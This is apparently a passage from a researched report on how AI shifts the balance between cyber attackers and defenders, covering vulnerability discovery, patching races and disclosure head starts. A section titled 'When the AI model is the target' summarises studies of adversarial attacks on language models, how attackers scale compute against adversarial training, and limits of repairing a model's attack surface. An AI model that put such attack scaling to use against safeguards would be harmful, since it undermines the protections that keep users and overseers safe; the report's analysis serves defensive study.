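If each failed try gives the defender a 50 percent chance of ending the campaign, an attacker prepared to make a thousand tries would succeed only 46 percent of the time, because the defender would almost always end the campaign within the first few failures. For a defender facing many low-effort attempts, learning from failed attacks can therefore matter as much as blocking each one.

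Lohn makes a similar point without the formula. A failed attempt does an attacker little harm unless it reveals the attacker's techniques or servers. More attempts mean more chances of discovery, and a defender who traces one attempt to its source may be able to disrupt later ones. An alert at one hospital can also protect others, since security companies automatically distribute the signs of a new attack. But a gang loses less from discovery if it can replace its servers cheaply and switch to another method.

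### Delays and control of the ground

Lohn's case for the defense is partly that defenders can slow an attacker down. Just as defenders in the physical world dig trenches and lay mines, defenders of a network decide which machines can connect, who has access to what, and how quickly anything happens. They can lock an account after several wrong passwords or hold a large file transfer until a person approves it.

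Such delays can cancel much of an AI model's speed. Suppose an agent can try 1,000 passwords a second and needs 10,000 tries to find the right one. Without a delay, it needs ten seconds. If the system locks the account for one minute after every five wrong guesses, the agent needs more than 33 hours, while an employee who has forgotten a password loses a minute or two.

Delay helps the defender most when somebody is watching the network. Against the team that has a 10 percent chance of noticing an intruder in any hour, an intrusion that takes a person 40 hours stays hidden about 1.5 percent of the time. A model that does the same work in four hours stays hidden about 66 percent of the time. If the hospital's approval rules add 24 hours of waiting, which the model can't shorten, its intrusion takes 28 hours and stays hidden about 5 percent of the time. On a network that nobody watches, the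 same rules would only postpone the theft by a day.

Defenders have a similar advantage in computing power. They can run a large model on their own machines and let it read everything, while an intruder has to use the victim's computers or send data outside, and may be detected doing either. Lohn notes that this helps only inside the defender's network. An attacker looking for flaws in publicly available code can search a private copy for months without anyone noticing.

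According to CSET's summary of Lohn's work, AI could help defenders more than attackers if it reliably does the tasks that overwhelm defenders, and if defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws and methods of attack. CSET calls this advantage "far from guaranteed." Delays also reduce productivity, and staff who have to approve hundreds of routine transfers may stop reading the requests.

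The NCSC has made a broader version of the argument, which *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* quotes: defenders can "shape the battlefield" so that it works better for them. Haigh's advice after the Zero Energy tests fits the formulas closely:

- Taking services off the internet if they don't need to be there reduces k, the number of ways in.
- Stronger logins raise h, the chance that each way in holds.
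- Continuous monitoring raises d, the chance of noticing each step.

If each point holds 99 percent of the time, halving the number of points from 100 to 50 reduces the chance that at least one falls from 63 to about 39 percent. Keeping all 100 and halving each one's chance of falling has almost exactly the same effect, but removing points is often easier, for example by switching off unused servers. Lohn suggests that if expert AI became widely available, small organizations might become harder targets than large ones because they have fewer points to defend.

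Defenders control their networks but may not know everything on them. A clinic, for example, can't switch off an old server it doesn't know about. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who said as head of the US National Security Agency's hacking team that network owners know which technologies they meant to use, while his team knew which ones were actually in use.

### When each maxim holds

The attacker's maxim fits attacks that need few steps and reach their goal at once. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other users' private information directly from websites, with few further defenses in the way. If such a theft takes one step and the defender notices that step 5 percent of the time, the theft goes unnoticed 95 percent of the time. An alert afterwards doesn't bring the data back. The maxim also holds only if there are many fairly independent ways in, and if failed attempts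 take little effort and are unlikely to be noticed.

The defender's maxim fits long intrusions through a network whose defenders are watching and able to act. It applies even more strongly when the attacker has to stay inside, as a spy does, because a spy has to break in again after each expulsion. Deadlines also help the defender. If an attacker wants to cut off a city's power during an invasion, the defender may only have to stop a few attempts before the crisis ends.

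Both maxims can hold at once for different parties. Suppose each of ten hospitals catches 81 percent of intruders, as in the example with 32 steps. Each can reasonably think it has the advantage. But a gang that doesn't care which hospital it robs, and tries all ten, has an 88 percent chance of getting through unseen at least once. If the first hospital catches the gang and tells no one, the gang still has an 86 percent chance against the other nine. If that hospital warns the others, and the warning raises their chance of noticing each step from 5 to 10 percent, the gang's chance falls to 27 percent.

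## How the balance changes as both sides become more capable

When a better AI model goes on sale, a gang and a hospital can both subscribe to it. If each finds ten times as many software flaws as before, the hospital may end up safer or more exposed. According to Garfinkel and Dafoe, the outcome depends largely on how much of the attack surface the defender can cover.

### Two searches for the same flaws

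Their model of vulnerability discovery has one attacker and one defender searching the same program, which contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker spends effort A and the defender effort D, in units that each find one vulnerability on average. The model makes three simplifying assumptions:

- The two sides' discoveries are independent.
- Nobody adds new vulnerabilities during the search.
- Each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until it has found everything.

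The attacker can't find more vulnerabilities than exist, so it finds min(N, A), the smaller of the two numbers. The defender finds min(N, D) and misses the other N − min(N, D). Because the discoveries are independent, the chance that the defender missed any given vulnerability the attacker found is (N − min(N, D)) / N. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is therefore

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

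The table applies this to a program with ten vulnerabilities and two sides that make the same effort. The last column assumes that each side finds exactly one vulnerability per unit of effort.

| Effort on each side | Expected zero-days | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

In OD-scaling, the number of zero-days the attacker finds rises and then falls as both sides search harder. At effort 1, the defender knows about only one flaw in ten, so the attacker's single discovery is probably a zero-day. As effort increases, the attacker finds more flaws, many of which the defender still doesn't know about. Beyond effort 5, the defender's extra discoveries remove more zero-days than the attacker's add. At effort 10, the defender has reached saturation, and the attacker gains nothing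 however hard it searches.

A model that makes both sides ten times as effective can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on how much effort they start with. The expected number of zero-days rises from about 0.5 to 2.5 if both start at effort 0.5, but falls from 0.9 to zero if both start at effort 1.

The last column is less encouraging for defenders. An attacker who needs only one zero-day is still almost certain to have one when each side has found 80 percent of the vulnerabilities. In a program with 1,000 vulnerabilities, an attacker can expect about ten zero-days even if each side has found 99 percent of them. Once each side has found half of the vulnerabilities, further progress on both sides reduces the number of zero-days, but it protects against this kind of attacker only when the defender has found very nearly all of them.

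### Armies, missiles and the four conditions

A simple model of ground invasion produces the same pattern. The attacker may strike at any of N points along a front, and the defender can't predict where, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker concentrates its force at a few points, but the number of troops it can use at each one is limited because crowded troops get in one another's way and are an easy target for artillery. The attacker also needs more troops than the defender at the point of attack, because advancing troops are more exposed than troops behind cover.

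In a simple example, a defender spreads its force evenly across a front with ten points, and an attacker needs a 2:1 advantage at a point to break through. At most one unit of each side's force fits at a point. If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 in the fighting, and gets 0.8 through. If each side has three units, the defender has 0.3 at each point. The attacker sends one unit to each of three points, loses 0.6 at each, and gets 1.2 through in total. If each side has five units, the defender has 0.5 at each point, and nothing gets through because the attacker would need to fit more than one unit at a point.

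Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. Allied deception had made the Germans spread their troops over many possible landing sites, and Sword Beach was already congested. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended every plausible site more easily, while the Allies would have had trouble fitting more troops onto the beaches.

The discovery and invasion models share four properties. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that together these are sufficient for OD-scaling, though not necessary:

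- **Local defense superiority:** Where the defender covers a point as fully as possible, an attack on that point achieves almost nothing.
- **Defensive saturation:** Above some level of investment, the defender covers every point that fully.
- **Gap exploitation:** At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one point so much better than the defender that the attack there succeeds.
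- **Aggregative success:** The attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, and something significant if it succeeds at one.

If neither side invests anything, the attacker achieves nothing. When both sides invest some, gap exploitation lets the attacker succeed at one or more points, and aggregative success means this counts for the attack as a whole. When both invest enough, saturation and local defense superiority make the attack fail everywhere. The attacker's success must therefore rise and later fall as investment grows.

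Missile defense shows what happens when one condition is missing. Suppose a warship defends itself against A missiles with D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability P, and a missile that gets past them hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Multiplying both sides' numbers by the same factor helps the attacker at every scale, because the number of interceptors per missile (D/A) stays the same and hits grow in proportion to the number of missiles (A). Suppose each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping a missile (P = 0.8), a missile that gets through has a 50% chance of hitting the ship (Q = 0.5), and the ship fires two interceptors at each missile. Ten missiles then score 0.2 hits on average, 100 score 2, and 1,000 score 20.

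The missing condition is saturation. Even if a ship had enough interceptors to form a wall around itself, they would interfere with and destroy one another. Saturation may be more feasible against swarms of armed drones, since defensive drones can hover, coordinate closely, and deal with several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider OD-scaling plausible in this case but far from certain.

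Offensive scaling describes only what happens when both sides grow at the same rate, so a defender that can grow somewhat faster than the attacker can keep up. If the ship fired four interceptors at each missile instead of two, 100 missiles would score 0.08 hits on average, fewer than ten missiles scored against two interceptors each.

### How many flaws are left to find

Even if software satisfies all four conditions, it may be so far from saturation that the later, defensive phase hardly matters. In a 2005 article that Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss, Eric Rescorla claimed that when a defender finds a vulnerability, an attacker is unlikely to have found it too. If so, defenders' searches would do little to reduce the attacker's supply of zero-days, and more searching by both sides would strongly favor the attacker.

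The discovery model is consistent with Rescorla's claim when a program has many vulnerabilities. If there are 10,000 and each side finds 100, the attacker can expect 99 zero-days. If each side finds 200, the attacker can expect 196. The number rises until each side has found 5,000 vulnerabilities, then falls. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the most sophisticated study of rediscovery at the time supported Rescorla's claim, though not conclusively. They and Rescorla therefore disagree less about this pattern than about whether defenders can ever find enough vulnerabilities to reach the point where the number falls.

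Recent measurements suggest that AI models are still far from finding every software bug. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 20 open-source projects as they stood at the start of 2025, measuring how many they found of 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found only 20.8 percent. Raising the spending on a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from $8 to $131 increased the share it found from 5.3 to 17.3 percent.

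These were ordinary bugs, and attackers may have no use for most of them. But if security flaws are about as hard to find as these bugs were, both sides are still at the stage where better models give attackers more zero-days.

Paina and colleagues also found a pattern that could prevent saturation altogether. When they ran the same model repeatedly, the results fitted a statistical model with a stable core of bugs that most runs find and an infinite pool of bugs that each run rarely finds. Let K(n) be the number of different bugs that n runs find altogether. If a defender and an attacker each make n runs, the defender finds K(n) and the two together find K(2n). The bugs that only the attacker finds number

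K(2n) − K(n)

If an attacker and a defender run the same model equally often, the number of bugs that only the attacker finds is the number that doubling one side's runs would add. Suppose one run finds 100 bugs and each doubling raises the total by 30 percent. The attacker then finds 30 bugs that the defender misses when each side makes one run, 39 when each makes two, and about 51 when each makes four. At that rate, the number keeps rising as both sides make more runs.

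Garfinkel and Dafoe found that OD-scaling still occurs when effort has diminishing returns, but their model assumes a finite number of flaws. A real program also has a finite number, though there may be too many rare bugs for any defender to find them all. Rare bugs may also be less valuable to find, since the bugs that all ten runs of Luna reported matched the maintainers' own fixes more often than the bugs from a typical run did.

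### New flaws and AI-written code

Developers keep adding flaws, contrary to the second assumption of the discovery model. Suppose they add b flaws a month and defenders find and repair a share s of all the open flaws each month. The number of open flaws settles where repairs match additions, and the number left after each month's search is

b × (1 − s) / s

If 10 new flaws appear each month, defenders who increase the share of open flaws they find each month from half to 90 percent eventually reduce the number left from 10 to about 1.1. An attacker who searches independently and equally well would know of about 90 percent of those remaining flaws. Defenders can approach saturation by finding a larger share, but they can't reach it unless they find every new flaw immediately.

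This calculation assumes that defenders find the same share of flaws no matter how many there are. If they can find at most 50 a month and developers add 60, the number of open flaws grows by 10 a month. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected discovery tools to favor defense decisively only if defenders could find the large majority of their flaws, and find them faster than developers added new ones.

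AI threatens this condition because it also writes software. Paina and colleagues note that coding agents already produce code faster than people can review it. If developers write ten times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, b rises from 10 to 100. Defenders who find 90 percent of open flaws would then leave 11 instead of 1.1. To leave only 1.1, they would have to find about 98.9 percent.

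The same models can also check code before developers add it to a program. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested eight AI agents on this task. The best four each found about three in four of the vulnerabilities, and the top three together found about nine in ten. If nobody had reviewed the code before, catching nine in ten would exactly offset a tenfold increase in code. With the same increase, a single agent that catches three in four would leave two and a half times as many new flaws as before. Whether AI-written code prevents saturation therefore depends on how thoroughly developers review it and on whether its flaws are as easy to catch as those in the test.

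### Whether users of the same model find the same flaws

The assumption that attackers and defenders discover flaws independently matters most for a model that anyone can instruct. Some measurements now provide evidence about Garfinkel and Dafoe's conjecture that automated tools tend to find the same flaws.

Paina and colleagues ran Luna ten times and Muse Spark 1.3, a model from Meta, five times. On average, a second run of the same model repeated 57 percent of Luna's findings and 63 percent of Muse Spark's. In the example with 10,000 vulnerabilities, if the attacker and defender search independently and each find 100, the attacker is left with 99 zero-days. If their findings overlapped by 57 percent, the attacker would be left with 43, without any extra effort from the defender.

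Choosing a different company's model may not help the attacker much, because different models seem to find and miss the same bugs. In one comparison, other models found one of the maintainers' bugs 87 percent of the time when all nine Luna runs had found it, and 5 percent of the time when none had. If their successes had been random within each type of bug, both figures would have been between 12 and 17 percent. *QuiLL* (2025) describes a similar pattern for older models and known vulnerabilities, in which nearly every model could explain some flaws and none could explain others.

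Different models often find the same vulnerabilities and miss the same ones. If three agents each found 75 percent of vulnerabilities independently, together they would find 98 percent, but the three leading agents in a test of code review found only about 90 percent. All eight agents together missed 23 vulnerabilities. These shared blind spots do little harm while attackers use the same models, because the attackers miss those flaws too, but they become dangerous once an attacker has a better model.

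The same test shows how much a better model can matter. GPT-6 Sol found 58 vulnerabilities that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 Sol found. If a hospital has the newer model and a gang has the older one, the gang can find four flaws that the hospital can't, but if they swap models, it can find 58. Correlation between the flaws the models find therefore protects a defender with the better model but not one with the weaker model, which makes the capability gap more important.

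Correlation between the bugs that AI models find also helps only defenders who search with AI. Within the same type of bug, the bugs found by one Luna run typically overlapped about six times as much with those found by another run as with those the maintainers fixed. The models reported more errors in arithmetic and comparisons, while the maintainers more often fixed programs that failed to handle some kind of input. A company that waits for its staff and customers to report problems would repair few of the flaws that an attacker's agent finds. A skilled human attacker might also find flaws that a defender's agent misses. The overlap between AI and human findings varies by model. *Active-SWE* (2026) reports that 48 percent of the confirmed bugs from Claude Opus 4.8 matched bugs that people had recorded, compared with 9.6 percent of those from GPT-5.5.

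These overlaps may not apply directly to zero-days, partly because models may agree mainly on flaws that resemble ones they saw in training. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared 14 models on the related task of repairing flaws. The models tended to succeed on the same real vulnerabilities but overlapped much less on artificial variants. Zero-days are unpublished flaws, so the overlap between attackers and defenders in finding them may be closer to the lower overlap on artificial variants.

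Models can also report the same false flaw. In one project in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), all 25 runs found the same four real flaws, including a database password written into the code. All 25 also reported that an attacker could insert commands into a database query, but that code was a mock-up that only looked vulnerable. Counting such reports as shared discoveries would overstate the defender's protection.

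The largest uncertainty is how attackers will respond. In these tests, every run of a model had the same instructions, and nobody was trying to find what others had missed. A defender benefits when both sides search alike, so an attacker has reason to search where the defender hasn't. The attacker can instruct a steerable model to look for unusual kinds of flaw or concentrate on neglected parts of a program. The defender can give the same instructions, but it has to guess which ones the attacker will choose. The overlap is therefore probably lower than 57 to 63 percent when an attacker deliberately searches differently.

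Finding the same flaw as an attacker helps the defender only after somebody repairs it, which can take time. For example, a diagram in *Vulnerability Finding*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, traces Anthropic's Project Glasswing from 23,019 discoveries to 88 published advisories.

### When the AI model is the target

An AI model also has its own attack surface, the inputs that can make it misbehave. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how attack and defense on this surface change with computing power. The paper mostly tested classifiers, models that sort text into categories, such as spam filters. The attacker used computing power to search for inputs that would make the model choose the wrong category. The defender used it for adversarial training, which means attacking the model, adding the successful attacks to its training data,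 and training it again.

On several tasks, five rounds of this training reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90 percent to below 20 percent. But attackers could recover by using more computing. At every model size tested, they needed less than twice as much computing to offset a doubling of the defender's, so if both sides doubled their computing, the attacker would succeed more often than before.

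As models grew, training them against attacks and attacking them both took more compute, but the attacker's advantage shrank. Howe and colleagues suggest that defense could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model they trained against attacks had about 12 billion parameters and they used only one method of defense. Their measurements still resemble OD-scaling in that offense gains first and defense might gain later.

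In October 2026, Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, reached a conclusion that sounds much more favorable to defenders. They proved that a defender who keeps testing and repairing a system will, with probability 1, eventually cover a finite attack surface completely. The proof needs three conditions:

- In each round of testing, every attack that still works has at least a fixed chance, ε, of discovery.
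- The defender successfully repairs whatever it discovers by the next round.
- Later updates never undo an earlier repair.

The proof follows one attack at a time. The chance that an attack still works after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. With N possible attacks, the chance that at least one still works is at most the sum of these chances:

N × (1 − ε)ᵗ

The chance that the defender has missed at least one attack falls toward zero as the number of rounds grows, however many attacks there are. With 1,000 attacks and a 1 percent chance of discovering each one in any given round, the defender can be 99 percent sure of having found them all after about 1,150 rounds. With a million attacks, it would need about 1,840 rounds for the same confidence.

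The first condition is a strong assumption, which is why a thousand times more attacks seem to require only 60 percent more work. A defender with a 1 percent chance of discovering each of a million attacks in a round discovers 10,000 of them, on average, in the first round. If the defender can test only one randomly chosen attack per round, ε is one in a million, and the same guarantee takes about 18 million rounds. The attack surface of a language model is far larger than a million attacks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten words to a message, too many for a defender to test one at a time.

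Testing might cover the attack surface if each repair stopped a whole family of attacks. Majumdar and Chavan extend their theorem to this case. Suppose a system has 1,000 working attacks in 10 families of equal size, and the defender tests one attack at random in each round. Covering every attack takes about 7,500 rounds on average if a repair stops only the attack tested, but about 29 if it stops the whole family.

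Howe and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack gave larger models substantial protection against a slightly different kind, but no model reliably resisted attacks that differed more. This is compatible with the theorem that defense succeeds if repairs are effective, lasting and broad enough, since this common method of repair isn't yet broad enough. Some repairs to ordinary software are broader. A programming language that manages memory safely, for instance, prevents an entire class of flaws without anyone having to find them individually.

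The second and third conditions are also hard to meet. Majumdar and Chavan note that further training can weaken a model's earlier protections, and that a test for an old flaw doesn't help if the defense starts failing that test again. Developers also can't update copies of a published model that people have already downloaded.

Even if all three conditions hold, the defender may never fully cover an attack surface that keeps growing. New abilities, such as reading longer documents or using more tools, allow attacks that weren't possible before. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender will still eventually cover each particular attack, but some other attack may work at every moment. If one new attack becomes possible each round and the defender has a 10 percent chance of finding and fixing each open one, about nine attacks are still open after a typical round, and an attacker needs only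 one.

They also ask whether an attacker would bother to search at all. In this part of their work, the two sides race to find a single flaw, and the attacker chooses how much effort to spend after seeing the defender's capabilities. The attacker wins the race with probability

1 − √(m × μ × c / (v × r))

or with probability zero if the square root is 1 or more. Here m is the rate at which the defender finds the flaw, μ is the rate at which it repairs the damage after a break-in, c is the attacker's cost per unit of effort, v is the value of access per unit of time, and r is the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort.

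In the illustrative example, v is 4 and every other parameter is 1, so the attacker wins half the time. A model that makes only the attacker four times as productive raises this to 75 percent. If the model instead makes only the defender four times as productive at finding the flaw, the attacker gives up. If it helps both sides by this much, the attacker again wins half the time, because there is only one flaw to find and so no attack surface to saturate.

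The improvements are no longer equal if the model also lowers c, the cost of the attacker's effort. If c falls to a quarter of its original value, the attacker wins 75 percent of the time, even though both sides became four times as productive. Quadrupling the repair rate would bring that back to 50 percent.

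## The race between exploiting a flaw and repairing it

The discovery model behind OD-scaling treats a flaw as worthless to attackers once a defender has found it. In practice, attackers can still have weeks to exploit the flaw before somebody repairs it and users install the repair. AI speeds up some parts of this race much more than others.

### Two pipelines

An attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and wait for users to install it. The defender tests the patch to avoid the kind of disruption Chismon warned about, but an attacker can still use an exploit that fails half the time.

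Releasing a patch also reveals the flaw. An attacker can compare the program before and after the change, a technique called diffing, and work out what the developer repaired. If the attacker didn't already know of the flaw, the patch puts users who are slow to install it at greater risk.

Defenders have traditionally relied on responsible disclosure for a head start. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the developer privately and publishes the details only after a deadline, usually 90 days. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for this to work. Attackers must not already know of the flaw, the developer must patch it before attackers find it themselves, and most users must install the patch before attackers can turn it into an exploit. AI makes all three harder to meet, and the paper cites evidence that the time from patch to exploit has already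 fallen from days or weeks to hours.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* describes a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the print-management software PaperCut. The first real break-in took the agents less than four hours, and the campaign compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries.

Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before it is publicly cataloged. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a count of 884 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in 2025. Attackers had exploited about 29 percent of them on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalog. That percentage covers only flaws that attackers chose to use, and only about 1 percent of the vulnerabilities cataloged for 2025 had confirmed exploitation by the end of that year.

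### A game with three players

Landolt and colleagues treat the race as a game in which an AI laboratory moves first. The laboratory can release a new model to everyone at once, give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of weeks, or withhold it from both sides. The attacker and the defender then compete over one to three flaws for 48 weekly rounds.

Each week, each side attempts one step on one flaw. The chance of success depends on the side's AI model, and a side that fails can try again the next week. Shipping a finished patch always succeeds. The share of users who have installed the patch then rises by about 11 percentage points a week, so everyone has it after nine weeks. An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week, causing damage proportional to the share of users still without the patch. Once a patch has shipped, the attacker can also try to reverse-engineer it.

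The nine-week figure comes from the security company Edgescan, which put the average time to fix a vulnerability in the software sector at about 63 days. Landolt and colleagues use this average as the time until the last user is protected. Because users in the game install the fix at a steady rate over the nine weeks, the average user waits only about half that long, so the game may understate how long people stay exposed.

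Nobody measured the success probabilities. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the probabilities from benchmark results and the developers' own documents. Five personas of one model are not five independent experts, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are right. These are the averages for the oldest and newest of the five models they rated:

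| Step | Weekly chance with GPT-4o | Weekly chance with Claude Mythos Preview | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the flaw (either side) | 7% | 31% | 4.4 times |
| Build an exploit | 4% | 26% | 6.5 times |
| Reverse-engineer a patch | 6% | 29% | 4.8 times |
| Write a patch | 9% | 31% | 3.4 times |
| Test a patch | 12% | 37% | 3.1 times |

When both sides receive each new model at the same time, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview. The defender's welfare barely changes, from -13.79 to -13.22. One unit is the damage from a week in which an exploit works against every user, so the defender loses the equivalent of between 13 and 14 such weeks with either model. Landolt and colleagues call this a Red Queen's race because both sides improve but the defender ends up little better off.

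Damage from attacks may have risen slightly despite the small welfare gain of 0.57, because welfare also subtracts 0.05 for each action the defender takes. At the estimated rates, patching two flaws takes about 20 actions with Mythos Preview, but would keep a defender with GPT-4o busy for most of the 48 weeks. Saving 20 actions adds 1.0 to welfare, which is more than the whole gain.

### Who finishes first

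Landolt and colleagues explain the result by the length of the pipelines. They state that the attacker has an exploit ready sooner than the defender ships a patch, because the defender has more steps to complete. Their own estimates allow a check. A step that succeeds with probability κ each week takes 1/κ weeks on average, so with GPT-4o the attacker needs

1/0.07 + 1/0.04 ≈ 39 weeks

and the defender, who needs one more week to ship the tested patch, takes

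1/0.07 + 1/0.09 + 1/0.12 + 1 ≈ 35 weeks

The same calculation for all five models, with nine weeks added for installation, gives:

| Model that both sides use | Attacker has an exploit (weeks) | Defender ships a patch (weeks) | Last user installs it (weeks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 | 43.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 22.2 |
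| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 | 19.2 |

On average, the defender ships a fix first with the two oldest models, and the attacker finishes first with the three newest. The general statement that attackers finish first leaves out this reversal. The defender always has more steps, but with the older models each step was so much easier than building an exploit that the defender still finished first.

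The attacker moves ahead because the estimated ability to build exploits grew about twice as much as the ability to write and test patches, not just because of the length of the pipeline. If every GPT-4o rate had quadrupled, the attacker would need 9.8 weeks and the defender 9.4, so the defender would still be slightly ahead.

The other part of the explanation is that better models don't shorten installation time in this game. With GPT-4o, the attacker is ready about 4 weeks before the last user installs the patch, and with Mythos Preview, about 12 weeks before. If all the rates had quadrupled, the lead would have been about 9 weeks, so attackers would have gained time even from equal progress.

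The reversal depends on the accuracy of the panel's estimates. If the chance of building an exploit with GPT-4o were 5 percent instead of 4, well within the range of those estimates, the attacker would need 34.3 weeks and the defender's lead would disappear. These times are also averages, so either side can win a particular race.

At these rates, shipping a patch can also become more dangerous as attackers get better models. An attacker with GPT-4o who starts from the patch needs about 17 weeks to reverse-engineer it, by which time every user has installed it. With Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about three and a half weeks, when roughly 60 percent of users are still exposed. In the game, attackers stop reverse-engineering patches once installation takes only about two weeks. Landolt and colleagues found that the outcome depends little on the reverse-engineering rate, because attackers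 can build an exploit almost as easily from a flaw they discover themselves. It depends most on the rates for writing and testing patches.

### A head start for the defender

The defender does much better when it has the more capable model. If the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only its predecessor, Opus 4.6, the defender's welfare rises from -13.22 to -9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26. The expected time for the defender to ship a fix is 10.2 weeks, and the expected time for the attacker to be ready is 11.7 weeks, so the defender is ahead again.

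A laboratory can create such a gap by giving defenders the model first, as Anthropic did with selected partners in Project Glasswing. Landolt and colleagues calculate that the best head start for Mythos Preview is 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. The 24-week head start achieves nearly all of the possible gain. Both figures assume a penalty to the laboratory of 0.05 per week of delay, and there are no public data on this penalty. When they varied the estimated rates at random, some head start was still the laboratory's best choice in 80 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the pair of models.

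A gap plausibly helps, but how much it helps depends on how often the game allows an attempt. One attempt per week is very slow for an AI model and doesn't fit the evidence that exploits appear within hours of a patch. In a test that Pesoli and colleagues discuss, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks.

Suppose both sides could attempt a step every day, while installation still took 63 days. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the attacker would be ready after about 7 days and the patch would ship after about 10. A capability gap in the defender's favor would delay the attacker to about day 12, when nearly all users would still be unprotected. Based on these average times for a single flaw, the gap would reduce the damage by only about an eighth, compared with more than half when each side attempts a step weekly. A defender would then gain more by speeding up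 installation than by finding the flaw a few days earlier.

The game also has a single defender, but a repair may have to pass through several organizations before it reaches a clinic. The curl developer Daniel Stenberg points out in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that modern software contains many open-source components. If one of these has the flaw, the maker of the clinic's software may first have to build the repaired component into its product and test the product again.

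### When attackers multiply around a flaw

Unlike Landolt and colleagues' game, which has one attacker, the October 2026 model in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* has a growing number. Each attacker working on an unrepaired flaw attracts others, for example by sharing a method, and mathematicians call this kind of growth a branching process.

Each active attacker attracts new ones at a rate λ. Each attacker also exploits the flaw at a rate θ and then leaves, so the group grows at a rate of λ − θ. More attackers arrive independently at a constant rate. On the other side, new flaws appear at a rate γ, the defender discovers each one at a rate δ, and a repair team patches the discovered flaws one at a time at a rate μ. The expected number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if

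λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ

Attackers must therefore multiply more slowly than the defender discovers flaws, and more slowly than the effective rate of patching, μ − γ. The effective rate is lower than μ because flaws wait in a queue to be patched. If a team can patch one flaw a week and 0.8 new ones arrive each week, each discovered flaw takes 1/(1 − 0.8), or five weeks, from entering the queue to being patched, although the patch itself takes only one.

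The first condition follows from two exponentials. The chance that a flaw is still undiscovered after t weeks shrinks like e^(−δt), while the number of attackers around it grows like e^((λ−θ)t). If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance shrinks, the few flaws that stay hidden longest attract so many exploits that the average number per flaw has no upper limit, even though most flaws may be exploited only a few times. The second condition works the same way for flaws waiting in the queue.

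The table shows why a defender can't rely on only one of the two rates. The first two rows are worked examples from the paper, and the others apply its formula to further cases.

| Case | Attackers' growth | Discovery | Effective patching | Expected exploits per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| AI doubles both sides' rates | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | No limit |
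| Attack doubles, patching alone rises tenfold | 0.55 | 0.25 | 9.20 | No limit |
| Attack doubles, discovery alone rises tenfold | 0.55 | 2.50 | 0.20 | No limit |
| Attack doubles, discovery and patching both rise 2.5 times | 0.55 | 0.63 | 1.70 | 7 |

Very fast patching doesn't help with flaws that defenders haven't found, and very fast discovery only moves flaws into the queue for patching. If a defender has a fixed budget to divide between discovery and patching, and increasing either rate costs the same, the best split makes the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate.

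The result in the second row depends on which rates AI doubles. There, it doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and attract one another, but not the rates at which they exploit a flaw or at which new flaws appear. Because θ is fixed, doubling λ from 0.4 to 0.8 almost quadruples the attackers' growth. If AI also doubled θ, attackers would leave sooner and the expected number of exploits would fall to about 7. If every rate doubled, including that of new flaws, everything would happen twice as fast and the expected number would still be 34.

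Unlimited growth is also unrealistic, since the numbers of criminals and computers are limited. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* includes a second version in which attackers' interest in a flaw fades with time, and the expected number of exploits is always finite. The threshold is best read as a warning about flaws that stay open for a long time. Near the threshold, a small loss of defensive speed can greatly increase the damage.

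### The people who read the reports

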